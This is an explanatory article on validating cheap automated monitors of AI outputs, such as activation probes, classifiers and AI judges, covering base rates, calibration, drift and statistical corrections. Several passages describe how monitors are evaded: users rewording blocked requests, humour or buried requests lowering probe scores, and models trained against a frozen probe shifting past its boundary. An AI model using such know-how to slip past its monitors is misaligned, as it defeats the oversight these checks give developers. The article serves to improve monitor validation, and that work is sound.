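# Validating cheap automated monitors of AI outputs before using them to steer systems

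## What a cheap monitor measures and what validation can show

A monitor is an automated measure that scores or labels what an AI system reads, writes or computes while producing an answer. Developers rely on monitors because a large language model in public use produces far more text than people, or the best available model, could check. Before using a monitor, a developer validates it by running it on cases that have a slower, more trusted judgement and counting how often the two agree. The developer may then report the monitor's scores, use them to block replies to users, or use them to choose which replies the system is trained to give. These uses sometimes come several model versions after the validation, and some of them change what the monitor measures. Whether the validation still holds depends on some elementary statistics and on how the developer uses the score.

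In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) built a monitor of this sort. It flags conversations in which a bad answer could do real damage, such as requests for medical or investment advice. It uses numbers that the chatbot's own model, Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, already computes to reply, rather than the text of the conversation. The monitor therefore adds little computation, about 16,000 arithmetic operations for each token (a word or piece of a word), compared with about 16 billion for a separate language model of modest size.

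The computation a monitor uses matters when it has to run on everything. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues put the extra computation for guarding one of Anthropic's models with a smaller one at about 25%. They assume 0.1% for a monitor that reuses the main model's internal representations, an illustrative figure because the true one depends on confidential details. They also consider a cascade, in which a cheap monitor decides what a second, more computationally demanding monitor examines. The extra computation is then the amount the first monitor uses, plus the amount the second would use on all traffic multiplied by the fraction of harmless traffic that the first passes on. If the first adds 0.1% and passes on 1% of harmless exchanges to a classifier that uses as much computation as the main model, the total is 1.1%.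 Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* reports about 1% for a system of this kind.

### Kinds of monitor

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, which each of the model's layers revises in turn. These lists are the model's activations. In Llama-3.3-70B, each list has 8,192 numbers and there are 80 layers. McKenzie and colleagues used the activations from the thirty-first layer. An activation probe is a small classifier that takes activations as input. The simplest kind multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the products and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. Finding good weights requires labelled examples, and McKenzie and colleagues used about 8,000 short texts that OpenAI's GPT-4o generated for this purpose.

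Text classifiers do a similar job from outside the model they monitor. They are separate, usually smaller models that sort text into classes such as harmful and harmless. An AI judge is a general language model that follows written instructions to grade another model's outputs, often for loosely defined qualities such as helpfulness or relevance. Judges that read the reasoning a model writes before it answers are called chain-of-thought monitors.

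Reward models come from reinforcement learning, in which a model produces an output, something assigns the output a number (the reward), and an algorithm adjusts the model to make highly rewarded outputs more likely. The model being trained is called the policy. People cannot score as many outputs as this training requires, so developers train a reward model to predict what people would prefer and use its score as the reward. Probes and judges can also supply the reward, since a monitor's construction does not limit it to one use.

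### The reference measure is fallible too

Validation measures how often a monitor agrees with a reference, such as expert labels or the verdicts of a stronger model, perhaps one that can search for evidence. If the reference is systematically wrong, a monitor can agree with it perfectly and make the same errors.

McKenzie and colleagues took their reference labels from GPT-4o and checked them by hand. On small samples, a human rater and GPT-4o agreed 87% of the time on whether a conversation was high-stakes, while two human raters agreed 78% of the time. This is fairly reassuring, though the raters were the researchers themselves. On a collection of prompts that often depend on cultural background, the figures fell to 75% and 58%. A monitor that does well on those prompts may mostly have learned GPT-4o's interpretation of "high-stakes", as the researchers note. They also excluded every conversation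 that GPT-4o gave a middling score, so the published error rates describe clearer cases than the full range real users will send.

Human labels can also be a poor reference. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, examined the usual way of validating an AI judge, in which several people rate each item and the evaluator combines their ratings into one "gold" label. Raters can disagree because their attention lapses, because a question is ambiguous, or because a form that allows one answer makes them choose between two reasonable ones. A single label hides which of these caused the disagreement. In a comparison of five commercial models as judges of toxic comments, the judge that ranked best under the usual procedure performed 34% worse than the one chosen after allowing for ambiguity. A poor reference can therefore distort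 a monitor's measured accuracy and also lead a developer to deploy the wrong monitor.

### Error rates and the base rate

Suppose a system produces 1,000,000 outputs, of which 0.1% are bad. A monitor catches 95% of the bad ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

| | Bad outputs (1,000) | Acceptable outputs (999,000) |
|---|---|---|
| **Flagged (10,940)** | 950 correct flags | 9,990 false flags |
| **Not flagged (989,060)** | 50 misses | 989,010 correctly left alone |

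Sensitivity is the share of bad outputs that the monitor flags, 950 out of 1,000. Specificity is the share of acceptable outputs that it leaves alone, 99% in this case, and the remaining 1% is the false-positive rate. Each of these comes from a single column of the table. Precision comes from the top row: of 10,940 flags, 950 are right, which is about 8.7%. More than nine flags in ten are false, from a monitor whose error rates look excellent. (Plain accuracy is no help, incidentally. This monitor is right about 99.0% of all outputs, and a monitor that never flagged anything would be right about 99.9%.)

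If 5% of the outputs are bad and the monitor is unchanged, it makes 47,500 correct flags and 9,500 false ones, and its precision rises to 83%. The increase is due entirely to the higher base rate, which is the share of outputs that are bad.

This effect has long been known in medicine but still causes mistakes. Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel (2026), in *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning*, cite a German public-health example in which a rapid coronavirus test with 80% sensitivity and 98% specificity has a precision of 2.0% when 5 people in 10,000 are infected and 81.6% when one in ten is. In their own survey, 93% of the physicians got a coronavirus problem of this type wrong.

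*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) shows how low a computer intrusion detector's false-positive rate must be for its alarms to be reliable when intrusions are rare. Its example is a site that logs a million records a day, 20 of which belong to real intrusions. If a detector flags 70% of those 20 records, its false-positive rate must be one in 100,000 for a little over half of its alarms to be genuine. At one in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms would be genuine even if the detector caught all 20, and Axelsson expected the person on duty to learn to ignore them. The false-positive rate is the limiting factor, and improving sensitivity hardly helps.

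Published test results may not show this, because researchers often balance their test sets. McKenzie and colleagues, for example, made half of their test conversations high-stakes. With the threshold (the score above which the monitor raises a flag) set for 1% false positives, their best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes cases, compared with 55% for the best language-model monitor. At those rates, the probe's precision is about 98% on a balanced set, but it would be about 4% in traffic where one conversation in a thousand is high-stakes.

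How much false flags matter depends on what a flag triggers. If it sends the conversation to a second, better monitor, false flags use some extra computation, and McKenzie and colleagues think that even a false-positive rate of 20 to 40% could be tolerable in a first filter. But they regard neither their probe nor most of the language-model monitors as fit to block users on their own.

Researchers often report the area under the curve (AUC, also AUROC), which doesn't require choosing a threshold. The curve plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen bad case scores higher than a randomly chosen acceptable one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect ranking. The high-stakes probe averaged 0.916, which sounds much better than 43%. Both figures are correct, but AUC averages over all false-positive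 rates, most of which are too high for any developer to accept. Cunningham and colleagues consider it unreliable at the low rates that matter in production, so they measured the area between 0.1% and 10% on a logarithmic scale instead.

Low false positive rates are also hard to measure. One of the test sets for the high-stakes probe held 86 conversations, 43 of them low-stakes. A single false flag among those 43 gives a rate of 2.3%, so the set is too small to show whether the monitor achieves 1%.

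A monitor is well calibrated if its scores match observed frequencies, so that about 80% of the outputs it scores at 0.8 are bad. A monitor can rank cases well and still be badly calibrated. McKenzie and colleagues found that their probes mostly underestimated the stakes relative to GPT-4o. Calibration also depends on the base rate. If a monitor is perfectly calibrated on a balanced test set and is then used unchanged on traffic in which one case in a thousand is bad, a score of 0.9 corresponds to a probability of just under 1%.

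### What can change after validation

The most familiar problem is distribution shift, where the inputs a monitor receives in use differ from the data used to build it. The high-stakes probe had an AUC above 0.99 on fresh synthetic texts like those it was trained on, but 0.916 on outside data, mostly real conversations. Part of the reason is that it had learned to react to particular words. It flagged a harmless question about collecting a food delivery through the emergency exit, but no longer flagged it when the word "emergency" was removed. Adding as few as 32 labelled examples from the new setting to the training data improved the probe.

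A shift in the base rate can change a test's sensitivity and specificity as well as its precision. *The predictive receiver operating characteristic curve*, a paper on diagnostic tests, points out that sensitivity and specificity stay the same only if the presence of the disease is the only thing that affects the test result. That assumption seems poor for AI outputs. When bad outputs become rarer because the developer has removed the blatant ones, those that remain are probably harder to spot, so the monitor loses sensitivity even though nobody has changed it.

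Monitors can also get worse when the monitored system changes. Activation probes are the most affected because they read the internals of one particular model. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) kept probes frozen while fine-tuning the model (training it further on a narrower set of data). The frozen probes performed worse, but retraining probes on the new activations recovered most of the loss. The information was therefore still in the model, but in a direction that the old probes' weights no longer matched. Fine-tuning for privacy hurt the privacy probes most, while safety tuning left the refusal probes fairly stable.

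Other results are more encouraging. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) applied probes from four base models, unchanged, to models derived from them. The probes still worked on the distilled models even though the internal representation had rotated. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) also kept the threshold fixed and compared false-positive rates before and after an update. Earlier researchers had reported lower probe accuracy at most layers after one of these updates, but the false-positive rate for that update stayed within the study's two-fold limit. On this evidence, a model update is a reason to remeasure both the monitor's ranking and its false-positive rate at the threshold in use, but it does not prove that the monitor has failed.

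Finally, the monitor itself can change. A probe's weights stay fixed unless someone changes them, but an AI judge consists of a model and a prompt, and developers revise both. McKenzie and colleagues tried four wordings of the same instruction and found that the choice could matter a great deal, especially for small models. Replacing the underlying model can matter just as much. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026) compared language models as monitors of misbehaviour. Some models hardly ever flagged harmless behaviour and others flagged it often, and those with few false alarms often missed more misbehaviour. A developer who swaps one judge for another may therefore see the reported rate of misbehaviour jump even though the monitored system's behaviour hasn't changed.

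### How hard a use presses on the score

These changes can happen to a monitor even when nobody acts on its score. Acting on the score causes further changes, and some actions cause far more than others.

Reporting exerts the least pressure because the grades aren't used to change the outputs. An AI judge grades a sample of outputs, and the average is charted. That average is usually wrong because an imperfect judge's misses and false alarms don't cancel out, but Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that a small set of human labels can correct it.

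Blocking and escalating go further, since the score decides what happens to each output. The model does not change in response, but the people using it might. Someone whose request gets blocked can reword it until it passes, and more of the traffic then uses wordings that the monitor misses. Cunningham and colleagues warn that their good results were measured against attackers who did not know about the probes and were trying to beat other defences. They add that an attacker who gets past the weak first stage of a cascade never reaches the strong second one.

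The pressure rises again when a developer has the model write several replies and keeps the one with the highest score. Each score combines the reply's true quality with the monitor's error, so the winner is likely to be both better than average and overrated. If quality and error are unrelated and follow bell curves of equal width, error accounts for half of the winner's lead over the average reply, on average. With ten replies, the monitor overrates the winner by an average of about 1.1 standard deviations of its error. With a thousand, that rises to about 2.3, even though the monitor's accuracy on a randomly chosen reply is the same as it was at validation.

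True quality still rises in that example, but by less than the score does. The problem is worse if a few unusual kinds of reply get very high scores they don't deserve, because a wide enough search will find them. Suppose a developer used the high-stakes probe to pick the "safest" of many drafts. McKenzie and colleagues found that humour can lower the probe's score on dangerous content, as can burying a dangerous request among harmless ones. The developer would therefore select some safe drafts and some dangerous ones that scored low because they contained jokes.

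Training repeats this selection many times, and each round changes the policy that generates the next batch. Training can therefore make the monitor's errors common, whereas picking the best of several replies can only exploit errors that happen to appear. Past some point the score may keep rising while true quality falls. This is called overoptimisation, and researchers have fitted formulas to how it progresses with reward models. Training itself also causes two of the changes described above. It produces outputs unlike those in the monitor's validation set, and it shifts the model activations that a probe reads.

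In 1975 Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, observed what is now called Goodhart's law: statistical regularities tend to break down once the authorities rely on them for control. He was writing about monetary policy, where a quantity of money that had tracked the economy well became a worse guide after officials began to steer by it. The most quoted version, that when a measure becomes a target it ceases to be a good measure, comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern in the 1990s. Goodhart's law describes a tendency, but it doesn't give a rate or establish whether a developer can do anything about it.

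The experiments in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) trained a version of Llama 3 8B against a probe for harmful content. When the probe was frozen, the model's activations shifted across the probe's boundary, and plots of the first five training steps already show the shift. When the probe was updated throughout training, its direction turned by up to about 90 degrees, so the final probe read a very different combination of activations from the initial one. A new probe fitted from scratch to the model trained with the updated probe could still detect harmful content, giving its highest scores to the word "bomb" in an otherwise harmless reply.

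## AI judges corrected with a small set of human labels

A developer who only wants to report how well a system performs can have an AI judge grade a large batch of its answers and publish the share that pass. Suppose the judge marks 10,000 answers to factual questions as correct or incorrect, and people check 200 of them. The developer wants to know the share of all 10,000 answers that people would accept. A positive is now a correct answer rather than a bad one, so sensitivity is the share of correct answers that the judge passes, and specificity is the share of incorrect answers that it fails.

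### Why agreement is a poor summary

Counting how often the judge agrees with people on the 200 labelled answers is an obvious check, but the result depends on the base rate, as plain accuracy does. If people mark 90% of the answers correct, a judge that passes every answer agrees with them 90% of the time.

Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, allows for this by subtracting the agreement that chance alone would produce:

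kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the rate at which two raters would agree if each kept their own overall pass rate but assigned passes at random. For the judge that passes everything, chance agreement is 90%, the same as the observed agreement, so kappa is 0. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1.

Kappa corrects for agreement expected by chance, but it still varies with the base rate, even when the judge's error rates stay the same. For example, a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 agrees with people 80% of the time on a set where half the answers are correct, and its kappa is 0.60. On a set where 90% are correct, agreement rises to 88% and kappa falls to 0.47.

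Agreement and kappa also don't show the direction of the errors. If the two rates were swapped, so that sensitivity was 0.7 and specificity 0.9, the judge would still agree with people 80% of the time on the half-correct set, and kappa would still be 0.60. But it would mark 40% of the answers as correct instead of 60%. Correcting the reported figure therefore requires knowing the two error rates separately.

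### When raters have good reason to disagree

Kappa, sensitivity and specificity all assume that each item has one right label. Most rating forms impose this assumption through forced choice, which makes raters pick one answer even when they find two reasonable. The alternative is to collect a response set, which contains every answer the rater considers reasonable.

Forced choice is a problem because people and models may settle such ties in opposite directions. If people who could go either way usually tick "not toxic", and a model in the same position usually answers "toxic", their labels will usually differ even though both would have accepted either answer. This can't be detected from forced-choice ratings alone. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025), the final version of the toxicity study described earlier, compared nine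 commercial models on 11 rating tasks. The judges selected using forced-choice validation performed up to 31% worse than those selected using response sets.

In the first version of the study, which judge is better depends on information that the original survey never collected. The toxicity data merged "not toxic" and "hard to say" into one option, so nobody knows how many of the people who chose it would also have accepted "toxic". Guerdan and colleagues tried several assumptions. If none of these people would have accepted it, Claude Sonnet 3.5 made the same allow-or-suppress decision as the human raters on 61% of comments, and Mistral Small on 6%. If 40% of them would have, the figures become 42% and 100%. Presumably Mistral Small called nearly everything toxic, which matches the raters' decisions once so many of them are assumed to accept that label.

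In simulations, Guerdan and colleagues found that one rating per item selected as good a judge as three did if the form offered a "maybe" option and told raters to use it whenever both answers seemed reasonable. On forms without that option, going from one rating to three improved the choice of judge more than any other change they tried. On 30% of items, a single rating led to a different allow-or-suppress decision from the one the whole population of raters would support.

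Careless rating damaged the ranking of judges less than forced choice did, because it affects only the human labels, against which all the judges are compared. But it distorted estimates of how common toxic content was. This matters for the corrections that follow, which all move the judge's average towards the average human label. If the form has biased the human labels, a correction will reproduce that bias, and the margin of error will not account for it.

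### Recovering the true rate

Suppose now that the labels are sound. The judge's passes come from two places. Correct answers contribute the true rate multiplied by the sensitivity, and incorrect answers contribute the share that are incorrect multiplied by the chance that the judge wrongly passes one:

raw rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives

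raw rate = true rate × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

and solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (raw rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee and colleagues apply it to AI judges.

If a judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, a system that is right 50% of the time gets a raw rate of 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.3, or 60%, and a system that is right 70% of the time gets 72%. The raw rates overstate the accuracy of both systems and shrink the difference between them from 20 points to 12. The formula recovers the true rates, since (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.6 is 50% and (0.72 − 0.30) / 0.6 is 70%. For this judge, the raw rate is accurate when the true rate is 75% and too low when the true rate is higher.

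The denominator, sensitivity plus specificity minus one, is called Youden's J. When the true rate rises by one point, the raw rate rises by J points. Because the correction divides by J, it magnifies any error in the raw rate. At a J of 0.6, an error of one point becomes an error of 1.7 points. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) found a J of roughly 0.05 when a model judged whether computer code was correct. At that value, an error of one point becomes an error of 20 points. When J is zero, the judge passes correct and incorrect answers equally often, so the raw rate contains no information about the true rate.

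### The margin of error

The formula treats sensitivity and specificity as known, but the developer has estimated them from a couple of hundred labels. Lee and colleagues add up three sources of uncertainty. In the approximate variance of the corrected rate, n is the number of answers the judge graded, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of labelled answers that people called correct and incorrect:

variance = [raw × (1 − raw) / n + true² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) / m₁ + (1 − true)² × specificity × (1 − specificity) / m₀] / J²

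With 10,000 graded answers, a raw rate of 60% and 100 labelled answers of each type, the corrected estimate is 50%, with a 95% margin of about 9 points either way. A margin computed from the raw rate alone would be about 1 point around 60%, so the interval would exclude the true rate. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with 1,000 graded answers and 200 labels. For most true rates, intervals around the raw figure almost never contained the true rate, whereas about 95% of the corrected intervals did.

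Having the judge grade more answers barely narrows the corrected interval, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the human labels. Choosing which answers to label can help. For example, if the judge passes 90% of answers and wrongly passes incorrect ones three times as often as it wrongly fails correct ones, the rule Lee and colleagues derive would assign about 168 of 200 labels to correct answers and 32 to incorrect ones. To do that, a developer needs a pool of answers whose quality is already roughly known.

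The difference between two systems can be estimated more precisely than either system's own rate. If the judge has the same error rates on both, the specificity in the numerator cancels, and the true difference is the raw difference divided by J. For two systems with 10,000 graded answers each, the 20-point difference above has a margin of only about 4 points, even though each system's own rate is much more uncertain. This calculation depends on the judge's error rates being equal across the two systems, a condition that is easy to overlook.

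### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, a method from 2023, estimates the same quantity in a different way. It takes the judge's average grade on all the items and adds the average difference between the human label and the judge's grade on the labelled items. Suppose the judge passes 60% of the 10,000 answers. On the 200 labelled answers, it passes 61% and people accept 51%. The average difference is −10 points, so the estimate is 50%.

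If people label a random sample of the answers, this estimate is right on average however bad the judge is. It never divides by J, so a weak judge can't push it to extreme values. The judge does affect the estimate's precision. The better it tracks people's labels, the less the human-minus-judge differences vary from item to item, and the fewer human labels the developer needs.

One way to compare the two methods is to calculate how many labels each needs for a margin of 5 points when the true rate is 50%. The figures below assume that the labelled answers are a random sample and that the judge has graded enough answers to make its own sampling error negligible. "Human labels alone" means averaging the labels and ignoring the judge.

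| Method | Labels needed, judge with sensitivity 0.9 and specificity 0.7 | Labels needed, judge with 0.95 for both |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 384 | 384 |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | about 640 | about 90 |
| Prediction-powered inference | about 290 | about 80 |

With the weaker judge, the Rogan–Gladen correction needs more human labels than using the labels alone. A developer with 200 labels would get a tighter estimate by averaging them and discarding the judge's 10,000 grades. Prediction-powered inference reduces the number of labels needed by about a quarter with the weaker judge, but large reductions require the better judge.

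Lee and colleagues worked out when the Rogan–Gladen correction beats using human labels alone. If a judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85% for the correction ever to do better. At 90%, it does better when the true rate is between about 17% and 83%. They then measured seven current judges on Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote on which of two anonymous models gave the better answer. None was accurate enough for the correction to beat human labels alone, although stronger models such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of how well models follow instructions. Judges therefore have to be tested on each task.

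### What the correction did to real rankings

Lee and colleagues also used the Chatbot Arena votes to test the correction on real grades. They took six models whose win rates against opponents were known from the votes and had GPT-4.1-mini grade the same pairs of answers. In each of 100 trials, they used a random tenth of the pairs as the labelled set and estimated the win rates on the rest. The correction moved the average bias towards zero for all six models, and its 95% intervals contained the true win rate in 95 to 99% of trials.

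The intervals were also 18 to 27 points wide, too wide to separate models with close true win rates, such as GPT-4 (85.0%) and Claude-v1 (78.6%), or Alpaca-13B (35.8%) and FastChat-T5-3B (30.0%). The correction's effect on the ranking of the six models depended on the judge. With Gemini 3 Flash, the raw grades never put all six in the right order in 100 trials, while the corrected grades did so in 37. With GPT-4.1, the raw grades gave the right order in 86 trials and the corrected grades in 46. When Lee and colleagues raised the labelled share from 10% to 40%, the corrected grades gave the right order in 75 trials and the raw grades in 61.

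Correcting an AI judge's scores with human labels removes bias but adds noise. This is worthwhile if the judge's bias is large or differs between systems. If the judge already ranks systems well and the developer only needs the ranking, correcting with a small labelled set may make the ranking less accurate. A correct ranking is not evidence that the judge's estimated success rates are accurate, so it doesn't justify publishing those rates uncorrected.

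### Using the judge's whole score

Rogan–Gladen works with verdicts of pass or fail. Many judges produce a score, perhaps from 0 to 100, and converting it to a verdict loses the difference between a narrow pass and a clear one. Landesberg and Narayan instead fit a curve that predicts the reference label directly from the judge's score, apply it to all the judged answers and average the predictions.

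The fitting method is isotonic regression, which finds the best-fitting curve on which a higher judge score never leads to a lower prediction. The average prediction on the labelled items equals the average label. A second version also accounts for answer length, because judges often favour long answers whatever their quality. Landesberg and Narayan then add the average remaining difference between label and prediction on the labelled items to get an estimate with a trustworthy interval. This is the prediction-powered formula again, with a recalibrated judge in place of the raw one.

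Their main experiment used 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena and five system configurations: Llama 3.3 70B, the same model with a different random seed, the same model with altered instructions, the larger Llama 3.1 405B, and a version told to give poor and confusing answers. GPT-4.1-nano was the judge. GPT-5, rather than people, provided the reference judgments, so the results show how well a cheap model's judgments can be made to match an expensive model's. The experiment didn't test whether GPT-5's judgments match people's.

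With reference labels for 5% of the prompts, about 250, the method ranked 99% of pairs of configurations correctly at a fourteenth of the cost of grading everything with GPT-5. Across all the sample sizes and labelling rates tested, it averaged 94%, compared with 91% for the raw judge. Calibration therefore improved the ranking only modestly, but it made the estimated scores much more accurate, cutting the typical error from about 8 points to about 2 on a 100-point scale.

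The cost figure can be reconstructed from the relative prices of the grades. A GPT-5 grade cost about 16 times as much as a judge grade, so grading five answers to a prompt with GPT-5 costs as much as 80 judge grades. The method needs five judge grades per prompt, plus a GPT-5 grade on 5% of prompts for one configuration only, which together cost as much as 5.8 judge grades. Using GPT-5 for every answer therefore costs about 14 times as much. Much of the saving comes from fitting the curve once, on the original Llama model's answers, and reusing it for the other four configurations.

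Confidence intervals are easy to get wrong here too when the labelled set is small. Landesberg and Narayan ran each setting with 50 random seeds, and intervals built on raw judge scores never contained the true value. When they fitted the curve but treated it as exact, the intervals contained the true value in only 15 to 52% of runs, depending on the setting. With 1,000 prompts and 5% of them labelled, uncertainty about the curve accounted for around 90% of the total variance. When they refitted the curve on 2,000 random resamplings of the data and added the average remaining difference each time, the intervals contained the true value in 93 to 99% of runs.

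They also tried to avoid generating new answers by reweighting the original system's logged answers, giving more weight to those the new system would have been likely to write. This method ordered 47% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. For the configurations that really differed from the original, only 19 to 49% of the logged answers resembled what the new configuration would typically produce, and weighting can't supply answers that are missing from the log. It is therefore better to grade a new system on its own answers to the prompts.

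### When the labels come from a different set of answers

Developers often collect labels once and reuse them for new versions of the system. Every method above then relies on something staying the same between the labelled answers and the new ones, but what must stay the same differs by method.

Rogan–Gladen requires the judge's error rates to stay the same, meaning that it passes the same share of correct answers and fails the same share of incorrect ones as before. The proportion of correct answers can change. Prediction-powered inference requires the average of the human label minus the judge's label to stay the same, and calibration requires the same of the average difference between the human label and the calibrated score. Both averages usually change when the proportion of correct answers does.

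In simulations, Lee and colleagues held the share of correct answers at 50% in the set to be graded and varied it from 25% to 75% in the labelled set. The judge again had a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. The Rogan–Gladen estimate stayed unbiased throughout. The bias in prediction-powered inference can be calculated from its formula. If only 25% of the labelled answers are correct, the judge passes 45% of them, so the average difference between the human labels and the judge's verdicts is −20 points. Subtracting 20 points from the judge's 60% pass rate on the set to be graded gives an estimate of 40%, when the truth is 50%. If 75% of the labelled answers are correct, the estimate is 60%.

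Landesberg and Narayan compared the Rogan–Gladen correction with their own calibration method on 9,999 pairs of answers, using users' preferences as the reference. With the same number of labels, their method had a typical error of 0.4 points and a margin of 1.5 points, while Rogan–Gladen, at the best of five pass marks, had a typical error of 6.1 points and a margin of 13.6. The gap arises partly because Rogan–Gladen divides by a J of about 0.4 and partly because it reduces scores to verdicts. The size of the advantage seems to depend on the set-up, since in a further experiment the errors were 0.9 points for their method and 3.2 for Rogan–Gladen.

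That further experiment also changed the proportion of positives in the labelled set without changing the other answers. When Landesberg and Narayan lowered it to 30%, against a true rate of 51%, their own method's estimate was 14 points too low, and at 70% it was 14 points too high. These errors occurred because calibration depends on the base rate. Rogan–Gladen's average bias stayed below 0.7 points, which Landesberg and Narayan call a genuine advantage of the older method.

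Still, both shift tests favour Rogan–Gladen by design, because they change the proportion of correct answers but keep the judge's error rates on correct and incorrect answers fixed, as the correction assumes. Real changes can alter those error rates too. If a new version of a system writes longer answers and the judge favours length, the judge's sensitivity rises and its specificity falls, so the old error rates are wrong. A calibration curve that includes length may still be right, provided that an answer of a given score and length is as likely to be correct as before.

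A new system may also make subtler mistakes, in which case both methods can fail. Suppose the judge's specificity drops from 0.7 to 0.5 while the true rate stays at 50%. The raw rate becomes 70%, and correcting it with the old specificity of 0.7 gives 67%. The developer would report a 17-point improvement when there was none.

Landesberg and Narayan propose testing for this with 50 to 200 new reference labels per system. If the average difference between label and calibrated score is not clearly different from zero, the developer keeps the old curve, and otherwise refits it or declines to publish an absolute figure. In their experiment, the differently seeded, differently instructed and larger models all passed. The deliberately unhelpful one failed because its calibrated score was 31 points too high. GPT-4o-mini also failed when it graded programs it had written itself, because the calibrated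 score was 6.5 points too high.

An audit of this size would miss many failures smaller than the 31-point one. For pass-or-fail labels and the weaker judge in the table, the audit measures the average difference to within about 6 points with 200 labels and about 12 points with 50, so a bias of 5 points would usually pass. The audit also checks only the average, so a judge that scores long answers too high and short ones too low can pass if the two errors cancel. The extra labels needed to check the four reused configurations in the main experiment would reduce the 14-fold saving to about 12-fold with 50 labels each, or between 9- and 10-fold with 200.

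If the developer can label a random sample of the answers being reported on, most of this dispute is resolved. The labelled answers then differ from the rest only by chance, so all three assumptions hold and the more efficient methods are the better choice. The case for Rogan–Gladen is strongest when the labels are old, the proportion of correct answers has probably changed, and there is reason to think the judge still treats correct and incorrect answers as it did before. The last condition rules out a judge that its provider has updated since the labelling.

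Correcting the average does not change the individual grades. In the running example, the developer can learn that 50% of the answers are correct rather than 60%, but the judge has still wrongly passed 15% of all the answers, and the corrected figure does not show which ones. The correction does not protect a developer who then uses the same grades as rewards in training.

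## Telling a changed system from a changed judge

Suppose the developer in the running example keeps charting the corrected score each month. The judge's provider then updates the judge, which lowers its specificity from 0.7 to 0.6 but leaves its sensitivity at 0.9. The system is still right 50% of the time. The judge now wrongly passes 40% of incorrect answers instead of 30%, so the raw score rises from 60% to 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 65%. Correcting that with the old error rates gives (0.65 − 0.30) / 0.6, or 58%, so the chart shows an eight-point improvement even though the system hasn't changed.

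The developer can't discover the mistake from the score alone, because the raw score would also have been 65% if the judge had stayed the same and the system had improved to 58%. Grading more answers would only make the 65% estimate more precise. A judge that becomes stricter causes the opposite error, and the developer might withdraw a good version of the system.

Updating a judge model can change how harshly it marks. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 language models mark 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school exam on a scale of 0 to 1,000. The 12 included five pairs of an older model and its successor, and in every pair the successor was harsher or more lenient, by up to 133 points. Checking each judge's correlation with human marks would have revealed little of this, because all 12 correlations fell between 0.47 and 0.56 even though the judges' severity differed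 by up to 219 points.

### Scoring the same answers again

In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) separates the two explanations with an anchor set, a fixed collection of answers that people have labelled. The developer sets the anchors aside before monitoring begins and doesn't use them to calibrate anything else. The original judge scores all of them, and the average difference between its scores and the human labels becomes the baseline. The judge doesn't have to agree with the human labels, because later checks test only for a change in that difference.

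Once monitoring starts, the current judge re-scores one randomly chosen anchor after every few live answers. The anchor answers and their labels are frozen, so changes to the system can't affect the comparison. If the average difference between the judge's scores and the labels drifts from the baseline by more than chance would explain, the judge has changed.

In the running example, suppose 100 of the anchors are correct and 100 are incorrect, and people accepted 50% of the set. The old judge passes 90 of the correct anchors and 30 of the incorrect ones, or 60% of the set. The updated judge passes 90 and 40, or 65%, so the gap from the human rate grows from 10 points to 15. The updated judge's specificity on the anchors is now 0.6, and correcting the raw 65% with the new error rates gives 50% again.

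Because the human labels never change, the developer doesn't strictly need them to notice the update and could instead compare the new judge's scores with the old judge's saved scores for the same answers. Sunkavalli used a paired check of this type with 20 fixed essays and caught four of the five changes in severity. The smallest change took about 100 essays to detect. The developer does need the labels to decide what to do next, because that depends on whether the new judge agrees with people more than the old one did and on what its error rates are.

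### Checking after every answer

An ordinary significance test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm if the developer runs it once. If the developer runs it again after each new observation, the chance of at least one false alarm keeps growing. Li ran a rolling test of this kind on streams of anchor scores in which nothing had changed. It raised false alarms in 75% of the streams from one dataset and 67% of those from another.

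Li's replacement is an e-process, which works like a gambler's account. The account starts at 1. Before each anchor is re-scored, it stakes some of its money on the judge having become more lenient, and the size of the stake depends only on earlier results. The difference between the judge's score and the human label is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so that 0.5 means agreement. The account is then multiplied by

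1 + stake × (rescaled difference − baseline)

In the running example, the baseline is 0.55. With a stake of 0.4, the account is multiplied by 1.18 when the judge passes an incorrect anchor, by 0.98 when it agrees with the label, and by 0.78 when it fails a correct anchor. For the old judge, these outcomes have probabilities of 15%, 80% and 5%, and the average multiplier is exactly 1, so the bet is fair. For the updated judge, the probabilities are 20%, 75% and 5%, the average multiplier is 1.01, and the account tends to grow.

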